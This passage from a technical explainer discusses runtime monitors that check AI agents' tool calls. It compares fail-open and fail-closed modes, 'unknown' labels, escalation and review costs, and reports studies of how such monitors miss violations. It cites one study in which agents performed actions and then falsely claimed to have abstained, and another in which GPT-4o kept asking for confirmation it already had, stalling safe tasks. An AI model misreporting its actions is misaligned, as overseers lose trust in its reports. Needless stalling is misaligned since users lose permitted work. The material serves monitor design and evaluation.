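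In one test, Shaw shut down the database for 20 seconds of each one-minute run. Over five runs, the fail-closed role had 199 of its 2,183 calls refused, and every call that ran had a recorded permission. All 1,888 of the fail-open role's calls ran, but 62 of them had only a note that no decision existed.

Requiring a record also slows decisions when nothing fails. On Shaw's laptop, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision, and one customer organization could make about 58 decisions per second. That would be enough for several dozen agents each making one call per second.

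Shaw's survey describes other systems that choose differently. NovaFabric, which records agent runs, fails open so that recording never delays the agent. A gateway for language-model traffic also lets its logging fail open, and its first version lost data in production without anyone noticing. Tracekit sets the fail mode by class of tool. This suits the support agent best, because the company could let account lookups fail open and make deletions, refunds and file transfers fail closed. Failing open benefits anyone who can make a labeler abstain, because every abstention lets another call through.

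A call can also get through when nothing has failed. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026), Oathpost received calls that did not specify a destination. It treated destination rules as "not applicable" and allowed the calls, even under a rule that permitted only listed destinations. An auditor could find the gap only afterward, in the record. For a call like call 2, which does have a recipient, the monitor should record U rather than "not applicable".

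### Calls that nobody evaluated

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* adds a third state, "unevaluated", for calls on which the monitor reached no verdict. The fail mode still determines whether the call runs. The new state only affects the statistics, which count the call as neither compliant nor violating. Oathpost does something similar for single rules. When it lost access to its call counters, it recorded the affected rules as "not evaluated" rather than passed.

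Suppose 80 of 100 calls complied with the rules, 5 broke them and 15 were not evaluated. The compliance rate is 95% if the company counts the 15 as compliant, 80% if it counts them as violations and about 94% if it leaves them out, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do.

Leaving out the unevaluated calls is fair only if they resemble the others, and one of their experiments gives reason to doubt this. They planned 2,000 test missions with one model but could score only 635, mainly because the model often returned empty text. They note that a model that returns nothing would plausibly have failed the task too. A company should therefore report the share of calls it evaluated, here 85%, beside the compliance rate.

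### Hold or escalate

Wang, He and colleagues propose a more specific response to unknowns than fail-closed or fail-open. In their scheme, each required check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the system takes the first response in this list that applies:

1. Deny the call if any check fails.
2. Escalate it to an authorized person if an unknown requires new authority or human judgment.
3. Hold it if the missing fact may become available with time.
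4. Allow it if every check passes.

A hold must have a condition that ends it, a deadline, and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. The scheme is part of a proposed method for testing agents, and Wang and colleagues have not measured how well it works in practice.

Holding call 2 is appropriate if the company's address directory is temporarily unavailable. If the address belongs to a contractor who works inside the company, waiting won't settle whether the contractor counts as an outsider, so the call should go to a person. If the deadline is missed, refusing is the safer rule for a file transfer.

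When an answer arrives, the system has to check the call again, because the trace may have changed in the meantime. Suppose call 2 is still on hold when a person's approval arrives. R2's machine moves to its done state, so the recipient no longer matters and the file can be sent.

The person who reviews call 2 could therefore release the file either by identifying the address as the company's own or by approving the transfer. Approving the transfer would also release every later file, even if the reviewer meant to approve only one, because R2 needs only one approval per run.

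A second labeler is likely to help only if it has evidence the first one lacked. *Trident* (2026) applies similar reasoning to gaps in the policy that a language model writes for each task before the agent starts. If the agent proposes a call that this policy does not cover, and the call passes a separate root policy, the monitor asks the user instead of the model. The model has received no new information since it wrote the policy, and sending it the agent's requests would let the agent influence its own rules. At call 2, a stronger model that reads the same log still has no record of who owns the address.

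## When abstaining is safer than guessing

A company doesn't have to let its labeler abstain. It can demand T or F for every proposition, which keeps unknown labels out of the trace but does nothing about the doubt behind them. Whether the third label makes an agent safer depends on what the blocking policy does with it, so a comparison has to cover both. Four designs are common, here applied to call 2, where nothing in the log shows who owns the recipient's address:

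- Best guess: the labeler must answer, and it returns the value it finds likelier. TRAC's labeler has to answer in this way.
- Worst-case default: the labeler may abstain, but the monitor replaces U with whichever value is worse for the rule. For R2, it records that the file went outside.
- Abstain and refuse: the monitor keeps the U, and the policy stops the call unless somebody resolves the doubt.
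- Abstain and allow: the monitor keeps the U, and the policy lets the call run unless a violation is certain.

### One call under each design

Suppose a labeler looks for deletions under R1, with rates chosen for illustration. If it must always answer, it misses 10% of deletions and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless calls. If it may abstain, it misses 3% of deletions and abstains on another 12%. It also raises a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless calls and abstains on another 5%.

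| Design | Deletions that get through | Harmless calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 10% | 2% |
| Worst-case default | 3% | 5.4% |
| Abstain and refuse | 3% | 5.4% |
| Abstain and allow | 15% | 0.4% |

Allowing tool calls when the labeler abstains lets through more deletions than making it guess. Out of 100 deletions, the labeler abstains on 12. If it had to guess, it would catch 5 of those and miss 7, so allowing all 12 lets through 5 more deletions.

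This holds whatever the numbers are, provided the labeler's definite answers are the same ones it would have given if forced to label every call. Refusing unknown calls then stops every harmful call that guessing would have stopped, and possibly more, but it may also block harmless calls that guessing would have allowed. Allowing unknown calls blocks no additional harmless calls, but it also stops no additional harmful ones and may let through some that guessing would have stopped. A third label therefore protects customers only if the policy refuses, holds or reviews the unknown calls.

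Abstaining and allowing the action can still be reasonable where a mistake does little damage. *NavHarness* (2026) describes a navigation agent that must pass a check before it may stop. The check returns complete, incomplete or unknown, and the agent may still stop if the verdict is unknown. The worst outcome is an unfinished search. The system records "unknown" separately from "incomplete", so its developers can later compare each verdict with whether the task succeeded.

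Some experimental evidence supports refusing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, built a checkpoint that examines each proposed tool call and pauses it if a required field is missing, if the checkpoint cannot confirm the state the call relies on, or if a separate guard model finds no explicit authorization. They tested it with seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios, each missing one precondition, and 24 safe scenarios in which the user had supplied the precondition.

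| GPT-4o as the agent | Hazardous scenarios blocked | Safe scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safety policy | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| Policy in the prompt only | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Checkpoint before each call | 90.0% | 91.7% |

With the policy in the prompt, GPT-4o completed one of 24 safe scenarios because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint avoided this by pausing only when it could name a specific missing item. Across all seven models, it blocked 87.5–90.8% of the hazardous scenarios and allowed 75–91.7% of the safe ones to be completed. However, it reduced the completion rate from 91.7% to 75% for Llama 3.1 8B, which seldom hesitated unprompted.

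These results probably overstate how well the design works. The scenarios came from templates with exactly one precondition removed or supplied, so the checkpoint usually had a clear gap to find. In Call 2, by contrast, every field is filled, but the owner of the address is unknown.

### Fifty harmless calls in a row

Small error rates add up over a run. Suppose the same illustrative labeler checks a finished run of fifty calls, none of which deletes anything, and assume for now that its errors on different calls are independent.

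The forced labeler has a 98% chance of avoiding a false alarm on one call, but only a 36.4% chance (0.98^50) of avoiding one across all fifty. In the other 63.6% of runs, the monitor reports at least one violation that never happened.

For the abstaining labeler there are three outcomes:

- Violated: a single false alarm makes R1 false, whatever the other labels are. The probability is 1 − 0.996^50, or 18.2%.
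- Satisfied: every label has to be a correct F. The labeler gets one call right with probability 1 − 0.05 − 0.004 = 0.946, and all fifty with probability 0.946^50, or 6.2%.
- Inconclusive: no false alarm occurs, but at least one label is unknown. This covers the remaining 75.6%.

Abstention cuts false violations by more than two thirds, but it leaves only one compliant run in sixteen with a "satisfied" verdict. If a person reviews every run without that verdict, the forced labeler sends 64 of 100 compliant runs to review and the abstaining labeler sends 94. The forced labeler averages one false-alarm label per run, while the abstaining labeler averages 0.2 false-alarm labels and 2.5 unknowns.

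Abstention adds work on harmless runs, but it gives the company a chance to catch deletions that the forced labeler would have missed. A reviewer can clear a false alarm because the alarm shows where to look, but has no reason to open a missed deletion, which is labeled F like every harmless call. In the example, abstaining turns 7 of every 10 missed deletions into unknowns that a reviewer can check.

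The labeler has to abstain on far fewer than 5% of calls to reduce the review load. Half of all harmless fifty-call runs will end satisfied only if unknowns and false alarms together make up no more than 1.4% of calls. A language model is unlikely to stay within that limit on hard propositions.

The independence assumption makes these figures too pessimistic for many agents. If an agent makes similar calls in groups of five, and the labeler gives all five the same label, a run of fifty calls has only ten independent chances to go wrong. The forced labeler then produces a false violation in 18.3% of runs. With the abstaining labeler, 3.9% of runs end in a false violation, 38.7% in an inconclusive verdict and 57.4% in a satisfied verdict. One answer from a reviewer may also settle all five calls in a group.

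Alamdari and colleagues call basic TRAC "overly zealous" because one wrong label can leave a rule permanently violated. Label noise is one of their reasons for the version that resets, but a reset does not remove the false violation from the log.

### The case for a worst-case default

The worst-case default and abstain-and-refuse have identical rows in the table of designs, which is the best argument against having a third value. For rules in which each proposition has only one polarity, such as the company's three, the worst completion breaks the rule whenever any completion does. A monitor that fills in the worse value therefore refuses exactly the calls that abstain-and-refuse would stop. The default also works with any existing two-valued monitor, without state sets or new truth tables.

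This argument is sound for a gatekeeper that enforces only R1 and R2 and never escalates. The difference is in what the monitor records and what happens when a second rule uses the same label.

Using a default label for unknowns records doubts as facts. After call 2, the log shows a file sent outside the company without approval, though nobody knows whether that happened. Over the fifty harmless calls, an auditor who used the default would report a violation in 93.8% of runs, because every run with at least one unknown or false alarm would count. Keeping the unknowns lowers this to 18.2%, and the other doubtful runs appear as inconclusive. Staff who find that nearly every reported violation is false will probably stop reading the reports.

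Kekatos and colleagues give a small example of this. For the attack that only their word list caught, the full system returned "presumably violated", while MonPoly, which has two verdicts, reported a definite violation. MonPoly's verdict was right because the event was part of an attack, but a harmless note with the same words would have produced the same log entry.

The other difficulty is that no single default is strict for every rule. Suppose the company adds a rule, R4, that nobody may change a file once a person has approved it. Assuming that an unclear message was not an approval is strict for R2 but lenient for R4, because an unapproved file may still be changed. Now suppose the agent receives an unclear message, then tries to change the file, and then tries to send it outside.

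| What the monitor records for the message | Change the file | Send the file outside | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| not an approval | allowed | refused | a change after approval |
| an approval | refused | allowed | a file sent without approval |
| unknown | held | held | neither |

With the unknown label, one question about the message settles both calls.

Each rule could instead have its own default, with "not an approval" for R2 and "an approval" for R4. This stops the same calls as the last row of the table. But the monitor must then record that the label was missing, so that it can fill in a different value for each rule. A log that marks which labels came from a default also keeps this information. Both approaches in effect combine three-valued labels with a two-valued calculation, which is a good way to build a gatekeeper for rules of this kind.

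### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to allow a doubtful call, refuse it or ask a person comes down to three costs. Let M be the cost of letting a violation through, B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless call, and R the cost of a review. Let q be the probability that the call would break the rule. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

- allow the call: q × M
- refuse the call: (1 − q) × B
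- review the call: R

Asking for a review is the best choice when R is less than both the expected loss from allowing the call, qM, and the expected loss from refusing it, (1 − q)B. With the illustrative values M = 1,000, B = 10 and R = 2, the company should ask for a review when q is between R/M = 0.002 and 1 − R/B = 0.8. It should allow the call when q is below that range and refuse it when q is above. If no reviewer is available, refusing has a lower expected loss than allowing once q passes about 0.01.

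The arithmetic resembles Chow's rule for labels, but q is not the labeler's probability. It depends on the rule and on the state of its machine. Suppose the labeler gives a 0.3 probability that an address is outside the company:

| State of R2 before the file is sent | q | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| nobody has approved | 0.3 | review |
| an earlier message was an approval with probability 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | review |
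| an earlier message was an approval with probability 0.995 | 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0015 | allow |
| a person has certainly approved | 0 | allow |

The label is equally doubtful in all four rows, so a fixed threshold on the labeler's confidence would send all four to review, even though a review could not change anything in the last row. The products in the middle rows are valid only if the two doubts are independent. If an attacker both wrote the unclear message and chose the address, the doubts are not independent, and q is higher than the product.

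The frequency of violations matters too. Under R1, the illustrative labeler abstains on 12% of deletions and 5% of harmless calls. If one call in 1,000 is a deletion, the probability that an unknown call is one is

0.001 × 0.12 / (0.001 × 0.12 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.0024,

which is just enough to justify a review. If one call in 10,000 is a deletion, q falls to 0.00024, and at these costs the company should let unknown calls run. The break-even point is about one deletion in 1,200 calls. A company that finds this unacceptable has probably set M too low. Losing a customer's records may well cost more than a hundred times as much as a needless refusal.

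Reviewers also make mistakes, and when M is large, even a small error rate changes which option is best. If the reviewer approves 5% of violations, a review costs 2 + q × 0.05 × 1,000, or 2 + 50q. At q = 0.3 that is 17, while refusing costs 7. The range in which review is the lowest-cost option shrinks from 0.002–0.8 to about 0.002–0.13. Above that range, the company does better to refuse the call and let the agent find another way to do its task.

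M and B differ between companies and between tools, so no single setting is right for all of them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian reach the same conclusion about their guard model and leave its strictness for each deployment to set.

### Errors that labelers share

A second language model is a cheaper reviewer than a person, but it is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two labelers each miss 10% of deletions. If their errors are independent, 1% of deletions get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among ten judges, the share is 0.01 + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.9%. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 8.2%, so the second labeler adds little compared with the 10% that one labeler misses alone.

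A less accurate labeler can then be the better choice. If it misses 20% of deletions, but independently of the first labeler, only 2% of deletions get past both. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) argues that, under a fixed budget for verifiers, an accurate verifier can be a poor next query if its errors duplicate the evidence already collected, while a weaker one may help because it fails on different cases.

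Shared errors do the most harm when a monitor returns U only if its labelers disagree. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) measured how often agreement is misleading on a closely related task. Four models classified each condition in a rule by whether a fixed check could settle it, such as comparing two dates, or whether it needed judgment, such as deciding if a conflict of interest is "material". A monitor's designer has to make the same distinction when choosing which propositions to leave to ordinary code.

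The four models often disagreed about conditions taken from regulations, but when they all agreed that a fixed check would be enough, they were right 97% of the time. When they all agreed on this for the rules of a working AI agent, they were right only 83% of the time, because they erred in the same direction. Rhodes suggests that agent rules look mechanical because their conditions name fields such as "customer_consent_logged", even where applying them takes judgment. A language model produced the reference answers for both sets of rules, so the percentages are approximate, and the agent's rules contained only 73 conditions.

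A company could not solve the problem by picking the most cautious model, either. GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four on regulations, where it wrongly called only 1% of the judgment conditions checkable, but the least cautious on the agent's rules, at 71%. The four models are old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, at 92%.

No policy for unknown labels can catch a confident error, such as the 3% of deletions that the illustrative labeler marks F even when it is allowed to abstain. A monitor can catch such errors with a different kind of evidence, such as a query to the address directory or a record of the database before and after the call.

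### Do abstentions fall on the right cases?

Any system that withholds some of its answers will give fewer wrong ones, even if it withholds them at random. If the illustrative labeler had abstained at random on 5% of harmless calls, its false alarms would have fallen only from 2% to 1.9%, and 61.7% of the fifty-call runs would still have ended in a false violation. Almost all of the improvement to 18.2% comes from abstaining on the calls it would have got wrong.

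Real monitors may withhold correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a simple monitor on agents that answer questions with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. The monitor withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor abstained on 33.5% of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

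Most of that gain came from answering fewer tasks, not from choosing the right ones to withhold. Withholding a random 33.5% of the answers would have left 55.8% × 0.665 = 37.1% of tasks with wrong answers, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right tasks. The rule about tool errors was useful, since 85% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The rule about numbers was worse than chance, since only 24% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, partly because it reacted to list numbering and parts of dates.

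On three open-weight models, the abstentions were no better than random ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 31.3% of tasks, but abstaining at random at the same rate would have cut them to 24.7%.

Those figures rely on a crude text match to decide which answers were wrong. Gurram later rescored the GPT-4o-mini runs against what the tools should have returned, and the monitor's results were worse. It had abstained on 186 of the tasks that could be rescored. The agent had answered 100 of those wrongly when it ran without the monitor, but a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the gap may be chance variation between runs, but Gurram withdrew the earlier claim that the monitor helped.

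The monitor also missed a more dangerous kind of error. When Gurram replaced one argument of a tool call with a valid but wrong value, such as a different patient's number, the rule about tool errors fired no more often than before. The altered call ran normally and returned a plausible result. A call that sent a file to a wrong but valid address would look equally normal.

This test covered withheld answers rather than labels under temporal rules, and its monitor was only a few lines of code, but a company can use the same method. It can have its labeler label every call in a set whose correct labels are known, then compare the error rate on the calls it would normally mark unknown with the overall error rate. If the two rates are similar, the unknown labels add review time without identifying the calls that the labeler is more likely to get wrong.

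High accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee that a system will abstain when it should. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 agents on 263 pairs of tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN*. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other had a single change that made acting wrong, such as a missing detail or contradictory records. On average, the agents handled 80.6% of the safe versions correctly and 59.1% of the altered ones. An agent that completed the safe version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain on the altered version.

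Conflicting evidence was the hardest case. The agents got both versions right in 28% of those pairs, compared with 67% when the problem was a missing tool. Among the failures in which the warning sign appeared during the run, 74% came after a tool had returned it. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it carried out the action and then claimed to have abstained. These agents were deciding about their own tasks, and a separate labeler with one narrow question may do better. The results are still a good reason to give the decision to a monitor that acts before the call.

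No published experiment seems to run three-valued and forced labels through the same temporal rules on the same agent traces. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) comes closest, but its monitors judge whole stretches of an agent's plan rather than labels under a temporal rule. A company can run the missing comparison on its own logs, using a sample of runs with labels checked by people and one labeler applied twice, once with the option to abstain and once without. For each rule and each of the four designs, it can count the violations that got through, the harmless calls that were stopped and the questions that reached a person.
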